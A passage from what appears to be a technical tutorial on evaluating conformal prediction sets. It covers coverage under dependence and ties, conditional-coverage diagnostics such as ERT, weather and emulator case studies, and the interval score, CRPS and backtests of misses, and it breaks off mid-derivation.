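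Models usually fit their training data better than new data. If the prediction sets are calibrated on the training data, the scores are therefore usually too small, and the sets contain the true value less often than they should.

Choosing among results causes a subtler error. If a developer tries 20 independent calibration sets of 1,000 cases and keeps the one with the lowest threshold to get the smallest prediction sets, average coverage drops from 90% to about 88%. If the developer adjusts the threshold until coverage on the test set is 90%, the test set has become a second calibration set, and measuring coverage requires new data. New data are also needed if the developer chooses a score function or a random seed after looking at test results.

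### Repeated splits

The coverage measured on one split is a single draw from the beta-binomial distribution, so evaluators often repeat the split. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends computing the scores of all held-out cases once and shuffling them many times. After each shuffle, the evaluator calibrates on the first n scores and measures coverage on the rest. The average coverage across shuffles should be close to the nominal level.

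This is a good way to find bugs, and the tutorial's own code for it contains one. A misplaced bracket rounds the quantile level up to 1, so the threshold is always the largest calibration score. With 1,000 calibration cases, average coverage would be 99.9% instead of 90%, and anyone who ran the code would notice. (The tutorial's code for constructing the sets has the bracket in the right place.)

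But the splits all reuse the same cases, so 100 splits are not 100 independent samples of new data. Shuffling also makes the scores exchangeable by construction. If no scores are tied, the number of hits depends only on which ranks the shuffle puts into the calibration set, so it has the beta-binomial distribution for any collection of scores. If summers have become hotter since the model was trained, each shuffle mixes old and new summers, so average coverage is still 90%. With 100 splits, the standard error of the average might be only 0.13 points, but it reflects only the variation between shuffles and does not measure how well the sets will cover next summer's temperatures.

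To learn that, the evaluator has to split the data to match how the sets will be used, for example by calibrating on earlier years and testing on the latest one. This gives fewer results, but they can reveal a problem in the data.

### Ties and randomised sets

Scores often tie in classification or when the outcomes are counts. Split conformal prediction includes every outcome whose score equals the threshold, so ties can only raise coverage. If 95% of cases have a score of 0, the threshold for 90% sets will almost always be 0, and the sets will cover 95% of cases. Hulsman proves the general result for independent cases: coverage given the calibration set is at least as likely to exceed any level as it would be under the beta distribution. So if many scores tie, high coverage is not evidence of a bug.

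Breaking ties at random, as in a rank histogram, restores the exact distribution. It also makes the sets random, since a label whose score equals the threshold is sometimes included and sometimes left out. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) studies more general randomised sets, which include each label with its own probability, and defines coverage as an average over these random choices.

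An evaluator can measure this average by drawing a set for each test case, as a user would, and counting the hits, or by adding up the probabilities that the sets include the true labels, so that a probability of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a hit. Both methods give the same answer on average, but adding up probabilities removes the noise from the draws. The beta-binomial distribution applies only to counts of whole hits.

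### Holding out whole storms

The beta-binomial distribution assumes that all cases are exchangeable. Cases that come in groups violate this assumption if the sets will be used on new groups. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, where they trained neural networks to predict how a tropical cyclone's maximum wind speed would change over the next 24 hours, using environmental measurements and the written discussions of US government forecasters. The 1,150 test cases came from 66 storms in 2022 and 2023, at six-hour intervals. A forecast that misjudges a storm at noon will probably misjudge it again at six in the evening.

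Azizi and colleagues split the data by storm, using 60% of the storms for calibration and 40% for testing, and repeated this 100 times. Shuffling individual cases would have put cases from the same storm in both sets, hiding the problem that real users face with new storms.

| Method for 90% intervals | Average coverage | Standard deviation over splits | Median width (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal, all cases pooled | 90.5% | 3.9 points | 39.1 |
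| Resampling whole storms | 92.0% | 3.6 points | 41.8 |
| Resampling whole storms, errors scaled | 91.7% | 3.1 points | 39.5 |

The ordinary method had the right coverage on average, but its coverage varied far more than it would under the beta-binomial distribution. With about 690 independent calibration cases and 460 independent test cases, the standard deviation would be 1.8 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.9 points, which would be expected with roughly a fifth as many independent cases. An evaluator who treated the cases as independent and measured 85% coverage on a single split would wrongly see strong evidence of a fault.

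The other two methods raise the threshold to allow for this uncertainty. They draw whole storms from the calibration set with replacement and compute a threshold from the drawn storms. They repeat this 200 times and use the 80th percentile of the thresholds. The scaled version first divides each error by a measure of how much five networks disagree, so it gives wider intervals where they disagree more. Azizi and colleagues call the 80th percentile a heuristic choice, and neither method has a finite-sample guarantee for dependent cases.

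They also caution that the standard deviation over splits is only descriptive. All the splits draw on the same 66 storms, so dividing it by the square root of 100 does not give a standard error. Every split also mixes storms from both seasons, so the study does not test sets calibrated on one season and used in the next. Average coverage was good despite misses on storms that strengthened rapidly, so coverage also needs to be checked separately for particular kinds of case.

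If the storms themselves are exchangeable, using one randomly chosen case per storm keeps an exact guarantee for a random case from a new storm. But 60% of 66 storms leaves only about 40 calibration scores, so the coverage of 90% sets would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points.

### When coverage departs from the beta distribution

Ramos and colleagues measure how far the actual distribution of coverage departs from the beta distribution. They use the Wasserstein distance, which equals the area between the two CDFs. Average coverage can differ from k/(n + 1) by at most this distance.

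Their model of grouped data is an extreme version of the storms, with b independent groups and g practically identical scores in each. The k-th smallest of the n = bg scores is then the score of the j-th smallest group, where j is k/g rounded up, so coverage on a new group follows Beta(j, b + 1 - j). With 1,000 scores from 50 groups of 20, the coverage of 90% sets has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for independent scores. Average coverage can also fall below 90%. With 15 groups of 100, k is 1,351 and j is 14, so average coverage is 14/16, or 87.5%. The guarantee fails because k is calculated as if all 1,500 scores were independent, when there are only 15 independent groups.

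A change in the size of the errors moves the whole distribution. Suppose the errors are normal and the score is the absolute error. If the standard deviation of the errors is r times as large in use as it was in calibration, a threshold that would have covered a share u of outcomes now covers

2Φ(q/r) - 1, where q = Φ⁻¹((1 + u)/2).

For u = 0.9 and r = 1.1, coverage falls to about 86.5%. A larger calibration set does not correct this, because it only reduces the variation in coverage around that value. Larger samples do make the fall easier to detect, since it is 2.6 standard deviations with 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test cases but less than one with 100 of each.

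When scores depend on earlier scores, coverage also depends on when the user makes the prediction. Ramos and colleagues analyse a series in which each score T follows N(0,1) and has a correlation of a with the one before. If the threshold is t and the last calibration score was z, the next case but ℓ - 1, which comes ℓ steps later, has coverage

Φ((t - aˡz)/√(1 - a²ˡ)), with the exponent l standing for ℓ.

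Suppose a = 0.6 and t = 1.28, so that the prediction sets cover 90% of cases in the long run. Coverage is only 68% one step after a high score of 1.5, but 99% one step after a low score of -1. Ten steps after either score, it is about 90%. An evaluator can therefore measure long-run coverage by leaving a gap between the calibration and test periods, but a user who needs a prediction for the next step won't get that coverage on each occasion. The calibration scores still depend on each other despite the gap, so the threshold varies more than the beta distribution implies.

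## How can one tell whether coverage holds for each kind of case?

Suppose a clinic has two equally large groups of patients. Its 90% prediction sets contain the outcome for 99% of patients in the first group and 81% in the second. Average coverage is 90%, so the sets pass a check of marginal coverage, but they miss the outcome 19 times as often in the second group as in the first.

An evaluator who knows the groups can count the hits in each. With 400 test patients per group, the standard errors are about 0.5 and 2 percentage points, so the difference in coverage is clear. This is much harder when nobody knows which features matter, or when features such as age and blood pressure vary continuously and no two patients are alike.

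### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for every value x of the features would avoid the problem. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that no useful method can do this without assumptions about the data. If a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 - alpha for every possible distribution of the data, its sets for a numerical outcome have infinite length with probability at least 1 - alpha. This holds at almost every x that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which means almost every x if the features are continuous. Vovk's proof builds on a lemma in Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

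The proof compares two worlds. Suppose the method learns from 1,000 patients, and the region around a new patient's x is so small that only one patient in a million falls inside it. In the first world, patients in this region respond to a drug much like everyone else. In the second, their responses are spread evenly over an enormous range, while all other patients stay the same. The 1,000 patients include someone from the region less than 0.1% of the time, so the data almost never distinguish the two worlds.

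In the strange world, the range can be made so wide that a set of any fixed length has almost no chance of containing the outcome. A method that guarantees coverage there must return extremely long sets for patients in the region. It will then return the same long sets in the ordinary world, where short ones would have been enough.

For classification, the same argument shows that each label must be in the set with probability at least 1 - alpha. With ten labels and a 90% guarantee, the sets must contain at least nine labels on average. A method can reach this minimum without using the data, by returning all the labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

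Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Any method with 99.5% marginal coverage achieves this. It misses at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. But 99.5% sets are usually much wider than 95% sets, and Barber and colleagues proved that essentially no method does better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size.

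These results rule out guarantees, but a method can still have nearly correct conditional coverage on real data, especially if the distribution of the outcome changes smoothly with the features. The evaluator has to measure the coverage to find out, and the argument about tiny regions applies to measurement too. A finite test set can reveal uneven coverage, but it can't rule it out for kinds of case it doesn't contain.

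### Groups chosen in advance

The method can guarantee coverage for groups that the user names beforehand. It compares each new case only with calibration cases from the same group, so the usual proof applies within the group. The user can also define groups by the outcome's label. To decide whether "spam" belongs in the set for a new message, the method compares the message's score with the scores of calibration messages that really were spam.

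Vovk tried this on 4,601 messages, with 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Averaged over eight random splits, the error rates of his 95% sets were:

| Messages | One shared threshold | A threshold for each label |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |

With the shared threshold, the error rate was also 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many. Vovk had expected the reverse, since messages with few dollar signs look more like genuine email, which had the lower error rate. An evaluator who guesses which groups to check may therefore choose the wrong ones.

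Separate thresholds need enough calibration cases in every group, and Vovk suggests avoiding groups with fewer than about 100. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition, which replaces groups with functions h of the features:

E[h(X)(Z - (1 - alpha))] = 0,

where Z is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this is ordinary group coverage. Requiring it for every possible h would bring back full conditional coverage, so in practice the user has to choose a limited collection of functions.

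### The common diagnostics

Suppose group j has nⱼ test cases. Let cⱼ be the share of hits among them, and let dⱼ = |cⱼ - (1 - alpha)| be its distance from the nominal level. The table lists the usual diagnostics, where G is the number of groups and V is the size of a prediction set.

| Diagnostic | Formula | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by group | cⱼ for each group | opposite errors within a group cancel |
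| Average coverage gap | (1/G) Σ dⱼ | coarse groups hide errors, small groups add noise |
| Worst group | smallest cⱼ | too low if there are many small groups |
| Coverage by set size | cⱼ, for groups with similar V | finds nothing if all sets have the same size |
| Coverage by outcome | cⱼ, for groups with similar Y | can make correct sets look wrong |
| Worst-slab coverage | smallest share of hits in any large enough slab | too low, especially with many features |
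| Correlation of hits with size | Cov(Z, V)/√(Var(Z)Var(V)) | finds only linear dependence on size |

A slab is the region of feature space between two parallel planes, containing every x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b for some direction v and limits a and b. The evaluator tries many random directions and ignores slabs that contain less than a minimum share of the test cases, such as 10%. Slabs don't suit categorical features such as hospital number, because the numbers are arbitrary labels and a range of them doesn't define a meaningful group.

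Opposite errors cancel when each group mixes cases where coverage is too high with cases where it is too low. If the clinic's two kinds of patient are equally common in every hospital, coverage is 90% in each hospital, so the average gap between a hospital's coverage and the nominal level is zero. Weighting each gap by the size of its group is common but doesn't solve the problem.

Diagnostics based on set size don't require choosing features, which is convenient for images or text. But they can't reveal uneven coverage when all the sets are the same size. This is the case for the climatological forecaster described earlier, whose coverage depends on the day's signal, and for split conformal sets based on the absolute error. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) can detect non-linear dependence between hits and set size, but only if the size varies.

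Grouping cases by outcome can make a correct interval look wrong. If Y follows N(0,1), the interval from -1.645 to 1.645 is a correct 90% interval. But it contains no outcomes above 1.645, so an evaluator who groups those outcomes together will measure 0% coverage for them.

### Why the worst of many small groups looks bad

Suppose the sets have exactly 90% coverage for every kind of case, and the evaluator divides 1,000 test cases into 20 groups of 50. Each group should have five misses on average, but some will have more by chance. The group with the most misses has about 9.3 on average, so its measured coverage is about 81.5%. This is close to the 81% coverage for the neglected patients in the clinic, even though these sets have the right coverage for every kind of case. Chance also produces an average coverage gap of about 3.3 points.

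For any collection of groups,

E[smallest cⱼ] ≤ smallest E[cⱼ] = 1 - alpha,

because the smallest value can never exceed the value for any particular group. The inequality is strict when chance can make different groups the worst. A search over slabs makes the problem more severe, since it compares thousands of overlapping groups. More features also give the search more ways to collect misses in one slab.

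An evaluator can correct for this by finding the worst group on half of the test cases and measuring its coverage on the other half. Or they can simulate random hits with probability 1 - alpha, repeat the whole search on them many times, and check whether the lowest coverage in the real data is unusually low compared with the simulated results.

### Predicting the hits

Braun, Holzmüller, Jordan and Bach, in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, treat this as a classification problem. Let Z be 1 if a set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) be the probability that Z = 1 for a case with features x. If p(x) equals the target 1 - alpha everywhere, the features don't help predict which sets will contain the outcome, and no classifier can do better on average than one that always answers 1 - alpha. If a classifier does better on new cases, by more than chance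 explains, coverage must differ from 1 - alpha for some x.

They measure this with a proper scoring rule ℓ and call the result the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT:

ERT = E[ℓ(1 - alpha, Z)] - E[ℓ(p(X), Z)].

By the earlier formula for the Brier score, answering h when the true probability is p has an expected loss of (h - p)² + p(1 - p). The p(1 - p) terms cancel in the difference, so

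ERT = E[(1 - alpha - p(X))²].

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to use a trained classifier h instead. This gives

ERT(h) = E[(1 - alpha - p(X))²] - E[(h(X) - p(X))²].

The subtracted term is never negative, so ERT(h) is at most the true ERT. The same lower bound holds for every proper scoring rule, because at each x no answer has a lower expected loss than p(x).

In the clinic, always predicting 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.0900, while predicting 0.99 for one group and 0.81 for the other has a score of 0.0819. The difference of 0.0081 is the square of the 0.09 error in each group. A cruder classifier that predicts 0.95 and 0.85 lowers the score by only 0.0065, which still reveals the problem but understates it.

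Braun and colleagues recommend a different scoring rule as the default, because its ERT is the average absolute error, E|p(X) - (1 - alpha)|. The estimate, called L₁-ERT, averages Z - (1 - alpha) over cases where the classifier predicts coverage above 1 - alpha and (1 - alpha) - Z over cases where it predicts coverage below, with all cases weighted equally. The classifier's prediction only has to fall on the right side of 1 - alpha, so L₁-ERT is easier to estimate than the squared version, L₂-ERT. In the clinic, the cruder classifier recovers the full 9 points.

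### Keeping the classifier honest

A flexible classifier can memorise which of its training cases were hits. If the evaluator measured its loss on those same cases, it would beat the constant even for perfect sets. Braun and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting:

1. Divide the test cases at random into, say, five parts.
2. Train a classifier on four parts and predict the hits in the fifth.
3. Repeat until every case has a prediction from a classifier that did not see it.
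4. Average the difference in loss between the constant and these predictions.

Braun and colleagues point out that the lower bound then holds on average. A particular estimate can still exceed the true value by chance or fall below zero. For 90% sets with nearly correct coverage, each case's contribution to L₁-ERT has a standard deviation of about 0.3. With 1,500 test cases, the standard error is roughly 0.008, so an estimate of 0.01 is weak evidence of a problem.

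The evaluator can also measure over-coverage alone by raising every prediction below 1 - alpha to 1 - alpha, or under-coverage alone by lowering every prediction above 1 - alpha to that value. Braun and colleagues tested this on sets that had 90% coverage everywhere when the target was 80%. As expected, the estimates were about 0.10 for over-coverage and zero for under-coverage.

Splitting the absolute error into over-coverage and under-coverage adds little if marginal coverage is correct, because the deviations then average zero and the two true parts must be equal. Splitting the squared error is more informative. Suppose the target is 90%, and coverage is 95% for nine tenths of cases and 45% for the rest. Both parts of the absolute error are 0.045, but the squared error is 0.002 for over-coverage and 0.020 for under-coverage, which shows that coverage is far too low for a minority of cases.

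### A test with eight features

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on simulated data with eight features, each uniform between -1 and 1. The outcome was normal with mean 0 and a spread of 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², so only the first feature affected it. They built 90% sets in two ways. Ordinary conformal sets, calibrated on 3,000 cases, had the same width everywhere, so they covered nearly all outcomes near x₁ = 0 but only about two thirds where x₁ was near -1 or 1. Oracle sets used the true quantiles for each x, so their conditional coverage was correct.

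The true average absolute error of the ordinary sets was 0.098. With 1,500 test cases, the diagnostics gave these values:

| Diagnostic | Ordinary sets | Oracle sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | -0.005 | right on both |
| L₂-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 | right on both |
| Average coverage gap | 0.016 | 0.014 | missed the error |
| Worst group | 0.868 | 0.881 | missed the error |
| Coverage gap by set size | 0.004 | 0.013 | missed the error |
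| Correlation with size | 0.000 | 0.019 | missed the error |
| HSIC with size | 0.000 | 0.000 | missed the error |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 | false alarm |
| Coverage by outcome | 0.341 | 0.186 | false alarm |

A clustering algorithm grouped cases with similar features to calculate the average gap and the worst group. In eight dimensions, most clusters mix cases from the centre and the edges of x₁, so the errors cancel. The paper's clustering rule would give about six clusters of 250 cases here. With clusters of that size, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.015, so both values in the table are consistent with noise.

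Worst-slab coverage was lower for the ordinary sets than for the oracle sets, so it was somewhat informative. But an evaluator normally has no oracle for comparison and would take 0.79 as evidence of a serious fault. The false alarm persisted even with 50,000 test cases.

### When a low value means little

A low ERT can mean that coverage is even or that the classifier is too weak to predict the misses. To see how much the choice of classifier matters, Braun and colleagues built conformal sets for eight real datasets and tried several classifiers with different numbers of test cases. The table shows what share of the largest ERT found on a dataset each classifier recovered on average.

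| Classifier | L₁-ERT | L₂-ERT | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv1.1, a pretrained neural network | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0 (GPU) |
| CatBoost, boosted decision trees | 70.3% | 49.0% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM, boosted decision trees | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Averages within clusters | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default because it is fast and nearly as good as the best classifier. Averaging within clusters, the approach behind the usual coverage gap, found less than half as much error. These percentages compare the classifiers only with each other, since nobody knows the true ERT of a real dataset, so the table would not show an error that all of them missed.

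A classifier also needs enough data to detect uneven coverage. If the sets cover only 45% of a group that makes up 1% of cases, 1,000 test cases contain about ten members of the group, with five or six misses among them. A classifier could easily fail to pick these out from the other 100 or so misses. It also can't find differences in coverage between groups that the features don't distinguish. A high value on enough held-out cases is strong evidence of uneven coverage, but how convincing a low value is depends on the classifier, the features and the size of the test set. Trying a second, different classifier is an easy precaution, but picking the higher of the two values brings back a mild form of the worst-group problem.

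The same researchers used ERT to compare 13 ways of building conformal sets on 12 datasets. Methods designed for conditional coverage had the lowest ERT values, but improving conditional coverage often made the sets larger.

### Weather forecasts around the world

Place is a natural way to group weather forecasts. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) checked the machine-learning models GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, each of which produces an ensemble of 25 to 56 forecasts. They took the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each ensemble as a 90% interval, and measured its coverage at every grid point for temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024. Most of their maps show forecasts five days ahead.

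They then corrected the intervals with an online version of conformal prediction. It widens each interval by an amount c at both ends and updates c as outcomes arrive:

new c = old c + η(miss - alpha),

where "miss" is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the steps. For 90% intervals, a miss raises c by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so c stays level when there is one miss for every nine hits. If the outcomes are bounded, c is bounded too, and the long-run share of misses must approach 10% even if the weather changes. (In practice, they adjusted a quantile level instead of a number of degrees, so that the same η suited every climate.)

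They ran this separately for every place, variable and lead time. The raw ensembles mostly had too little coverage, but sometimes too much. After the correction, global average coverage was almost exactly 90%. Standard measures of forecast quality improved or barely changed, so the correction had not made the intervals needlessly wide.

The maps show regional differences that the global averages hid. GenCast's raw temperature intervals had better coverage over the ocean than over land, NeuralGCM's had better coverage over land, and AIFS-ENS's had similar coverage over both. The correction helped GenCast's temperature forecasts most noticeably over the Andes and India, AIFS-ENS's over central Africa, and NeuralGCM's precipitation forecasts over the Sahara. Some over-coverage remained where it hardly ever rains or snows. Over Antarctica, NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals often contained only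 zero and the outcome was zero, so only an empty interval could have missed it.

The guarantee applies to each place over time, not to each kind of weather. Asch and colleagues also measured coverage on days when the actual temperature or precipitation was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Before correction, every model had worse coverage on these days. The correction improved this coverage on average, but only marginally for extreme precipitation.

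Asch and colleagues describe this as a type of conditional coverage, but it groups cases by outcome, so even perfect forecasts would have low coverage for extreme outcomes. The ideal forecaster from the earlier temperature example has correct conditional coverage, yet its 90% intervals contain only about 61% of outcomes on the warmest 5% of days. Some of those days were extreme because of variation that no one could have predicted. An evaluator could instead select the days on which the forecast gave a high chance of extreme weather to find out whether a model handles extremes badly.

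### Emulators of physical systems

Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, studied neural networks that imitate slow physics simulations. The four simulated systems, each on a 64 × 64 grid, were a simple flow, rising smoke, a quantum fluid, and a chemical reaction that forms patterns such as spots and mazes. For each system, they trained an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and a generative model based on flow matching. Each model predicted 100 steps ahead by repeatedly using its own output as input.

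For the conformal correction, they simulated about 100 new runs of each system. The nonconformity score was the error of the ensemble mean divided by the ensemble's standard deviation, and they computed a separate threshold for each grid point, time step and physical quantity. Coverage of the 90% intervals, averaged over all of these, was:

| Intervals | CRPS ensemble | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
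| Raw, simple flow (best system) | 87% | 65% |
| Raw, chemical reaction (worst system) | 43% | 34% |
| Corrected, the three systems other than the reaction | 90–92% | 90–92% |
| Corrected, chemical reaction | 99% | 98% |

Raw coverage declined steadily over time, which the averages hid. For rising smoke, the CRPS ensemble's coverage was 17 points too low at the first step and 53 points too low at the last. After the correction, coverage stayed within 6 points of 90% at every step for the three systems other than the reaction. Maps of these systems showed coverage close to 90% at most grid points, with some exceptions, such as a band of about 95% across the middle of the quantum fluid.

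Coverage for the chemical reaction seems too high, but this result comes from only 24 test runs. On another 48 runs, the same thresholds gave average coverage of 92% for the CRPS ensemble and 89% for flow matching. Most of the 48 runs had coverage of at least 96%, but four runs of the CRPS ensemble and five of the flow-matching model were below 80%, all of them mazes, spirals or spots. Greenbury and colleagues estimate that 24 runs would include no such failures about one time in ten, so the high coverage in the original test could easily be luck.

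The CRPS ensemble's coverage on the 48 runs varied by pattern, from 69% for mazes to 100% for gliders, which are small moving shapes. The 69% is imprecise, even though it comes from thousands of grid points, because there were only eight runs of each pattern and errors within a run are related. But the thresholds were the same for every pattern, and the guarantee allows high coverage on easy patterns to offset low coverage on hard ones.

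Good coverage also required much wider intervals. For the reaction, the corrected intervals were typically 18 times as wide as the raw ones for the CRPS ensemble and 8 times as wide for flow matching. For the reaction and the quantum fluid, the corrected intervals were wider than the whole range of the true field at 2–8% of grid points.

Using a separate threshold for each pattern would restore the guarantee within each one, but Greenbury and colleagues had only 17 calibration runs per pattern. The threshold for 90% intervals would then be the largest of 17 scores, which gives average coverage of 17/18, or 94%. The intervals for mazes would probably have to be even wider, while those for gliders could be narrower.

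## What can a correct coverage rate hide?

A useless rule that ignores the data, like the rule for labels in the previous section, can reach exactly 90% coverage. Each day, it returns the whole number line with probability 0.9 and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is 90% for every kind of case, so it passes checks of marginal coverage and of coverage by features. A miss today also does not change the chance of a miss tomorrow. Grouping the sets by size would expose the rule, but reporting their sizes is simpler.

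### How large are the sets?

The size of a set is the number of labels in it, its length if it is an interval, or its area or volume if it is a region. Researchers usually compare conformal methods on both error rate and average set size, as Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth note in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024).

One infinite interval makes the average length infinite, so it helps to also report the median length and the shares of sets that are infinite and empty. In many dimensions, a modest difference in width becomes a large difference in volume. A region that is twice as wide in each of ten directions has 1,024 times the volume, and taking the tenth root of that ratio recovers the factor of two.

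Having few calibration cases can also make prediction sets larger without changing their average coverage. When the score is the absolute error, the set's length is twice the threshold. Suppose these errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 °C. With nine calibration cases, the threshold for 90% sets is the largest of the nine errors, and the average length is 5.7 °C. With 1,000 cases, the average length is 4.6 °C. Average coverage is 90% in both cases. Dhillon and colleagues show how to estimate the average size from a single dataset, without repeating the calibration many times.

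Comparing the sizes of prediction sets is misleading when their coverage differs. For a temperature forecast with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the 90% interval is 6.6 °C long and the 85% interval is 5.8 °C. A method that returns the 85% interval but labels it 90% looks 12% sharper, although it has no extra information. An evaluator can first adjust both methods to the same coverage on separate data, or use a score that penalizes both length and misses.

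### The interval score

The interval score, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, does this for an interval from L to U:

score = (U - L) + (2/alpha) × (distance from the outcome to the interval).

The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome, and lower scores are better. For 90% intervals, 2/alpha is 20, so missing by one unit adds 20 to the score. If the interval runs from 11.7 to 18.3 °C and the temperature is 17 °C, the score is the length, 6.6. If the temperature is 19.3 °C, the interval misses by one degree and the score is 26.6.

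Honest reporting gives a forecaster the best expected score. Suppose the forecaster raises U by a tiny amount d. This always adds d to the length, but it reduces the penalty by 20d whenever the outcome lies above U. The change improves the expected score as long as 20 × P(Y > U) is greater than 1, so the forecaster should stop raising U when the chance that the outcome exceeds it is 5%. The same argument puts L at the 5% point.

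The table applies the score to the earlier simulation, in which the temperature follows N(x,1) and the signal x follows N(0,1).

| Interval | Average length | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster, x ± 1.645 | 3.29 | 90% | 4.13 |
| Too narrow, x ± 1 | 2.00 | 68% | 5.33 |
| Twice the ideal length | 6.58 | 99.9% | 6.58 |
| Lopsided, 9% of outcomes below and 1% above | 3.67 | 90% | 4.57 |
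| Climatological forecaster | 4.65 | 90% | 5.83 |

Three of these have exactly the right coverage, but their scores range from 4.13 to 5.83. The useless rule's average score is infinite because it often returns an infinite interval.

The expected interval score is lowest for the interval between the 5% and 95% points, which isn't always the shortest one with 90% coverage. If the outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the shortest interval runs from 0 to 2.30 and has an expected score of 4.30. The interval from 0.05 to 3.00 is longer but has a lower expected score, 3.97. The interval score is therefore unsuitable for judging highest-density regions.

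On real data, higher coverage doesn't guarantee a better score, and neither do shorter intervals. *Fabric retrofit scenario analysis under uncertainty for an urban housing stock* (2026) compared models that predict the environmental rating of homes. A random forest had higher coverage than CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, but its 90% intervals were longer (20.8 points against 17.5) and its average score was worse (30.2 against 26.5). In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), one model's 80% intervals for countries with moderately low fertility were narrower than its competitors', but they covered only about 63% of outcomes 11 to 15 years ahead and scored worse.

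Very high coverage can mean that a model has failed to adapt. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained model for time series, against classical methods on simulated series. In some series, a sudden break inflated the classical methods' variance estimates, and their 80% intervals covered 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3 covered 83% to 89% with intervals about half as long, and had the best interval score.

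### Scoring a cloud

For a cloud of samples, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also charges for both spread and error. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give the version for samples x₁ to x_M and an outcome y:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ - y| - (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ - xⱼ|.

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two samples, so that a forecaster isn't penalised twice for spread that reflects real uncertainty. The interval score depends on two quantiles of the forecast, while the CRPS depends on all of them.

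The double sum includes each sample's distance from itself, which is zero, so the second term is too small and the score too high. The "fair" version, which Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen credit to Ferro and colleagues, divides the double sum by 2M(M - 1) instead of 2M². With samples of 12, 14 and 17 °C and an outcome of 15 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 2 and the double sum is 20. The ordinary score is 2 - 20/18 = 0.89, and the fair score is 2 - 20/12 = 0.33.

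If the M samples and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the ordinary score is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/M on average. For N(0,1), the full distribution has an expected score of 0.564, but ten samples drawn from it score 0.621 on average. A model with ten samples per case therefore scores worse on average than an equally good model with 50.

The ordinary version also favors overconfident forecasts. If the truth is N(0,1) and a forecaster draws ten samples from a normal distribution with mean 0, the ordinary score is best on average when that distribution's standard deviation is about 0.83, while the fair score is best at the correct value of 1. The fair score assumes independent samples, though, so it doesn't suit successive draws from a Markov chain or a set of evenly spaced quantiles.

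### Why a good score does not certify calibration

A miscalibrated forecast can score better than a calibrated one, as with the rain forecasters earlier. In the table above, the intervals x ± 1 score better than the climatological intervals, but anyone who chose them for their score would be wrong to trust the 90% label.

A score also has no fixed passing mark. The ideal forecaster's average score of 4.13 is the lowest possible in this simulation, but nobody knows the lowest possible average for real weather.

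Even the ranking by score can be wrong when the number of forecasts is moderate. In a simulation by Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, five forecasters each issued 1,000 forecasts of 50 samples each, and the outcomes came from a skewed distribution. The forecaster who used the true distribution ranked third by average CRPS. With a million forecasts, that forecaster was among the best, as expected. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend reporting confidence intervals for average scores and using more than one scoring rule.

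### Misses that come in runs

Average coverage ignores the order of hits and misses, which matters when misses cause losses. For example, a bank with enough reserves for one bad day in ten might not have enough for four in a row.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for Verifying the Accuracy of Risk Measurement Models*, tests only the number of misses. If m of n intervals miss, let p = m/n and compute

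K = 2[m ln(p/alpha) + (n - m) ln((1 - p)/(1 - alpha))].

The statistic K compares how probable the data are under the observed miss rate and under the stated rate, alpha. If the misses are independent and have probability alpha, K exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. The test is weak when there are few cases. For 90% intervals over 40 days, it passes any number of misses from 1 to 8, which means measured coverage from 80% to 97.5%.

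Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, adds a test of whether a miss makes another miss more likely the next day. Suppose the 40 days consist of 20 hits, then 4 misses, then 16 hits. Coverage is exactly 90%, so K is 0. The 39 pairs of successive days are:

| | Next day a hit | Next day a miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 34 | 1 |
| After a miss | 1 | 3 |

The miss rate is 1/35 after a hit and 3/4 after a miss. With these two rates, the log-likelihood of the table is

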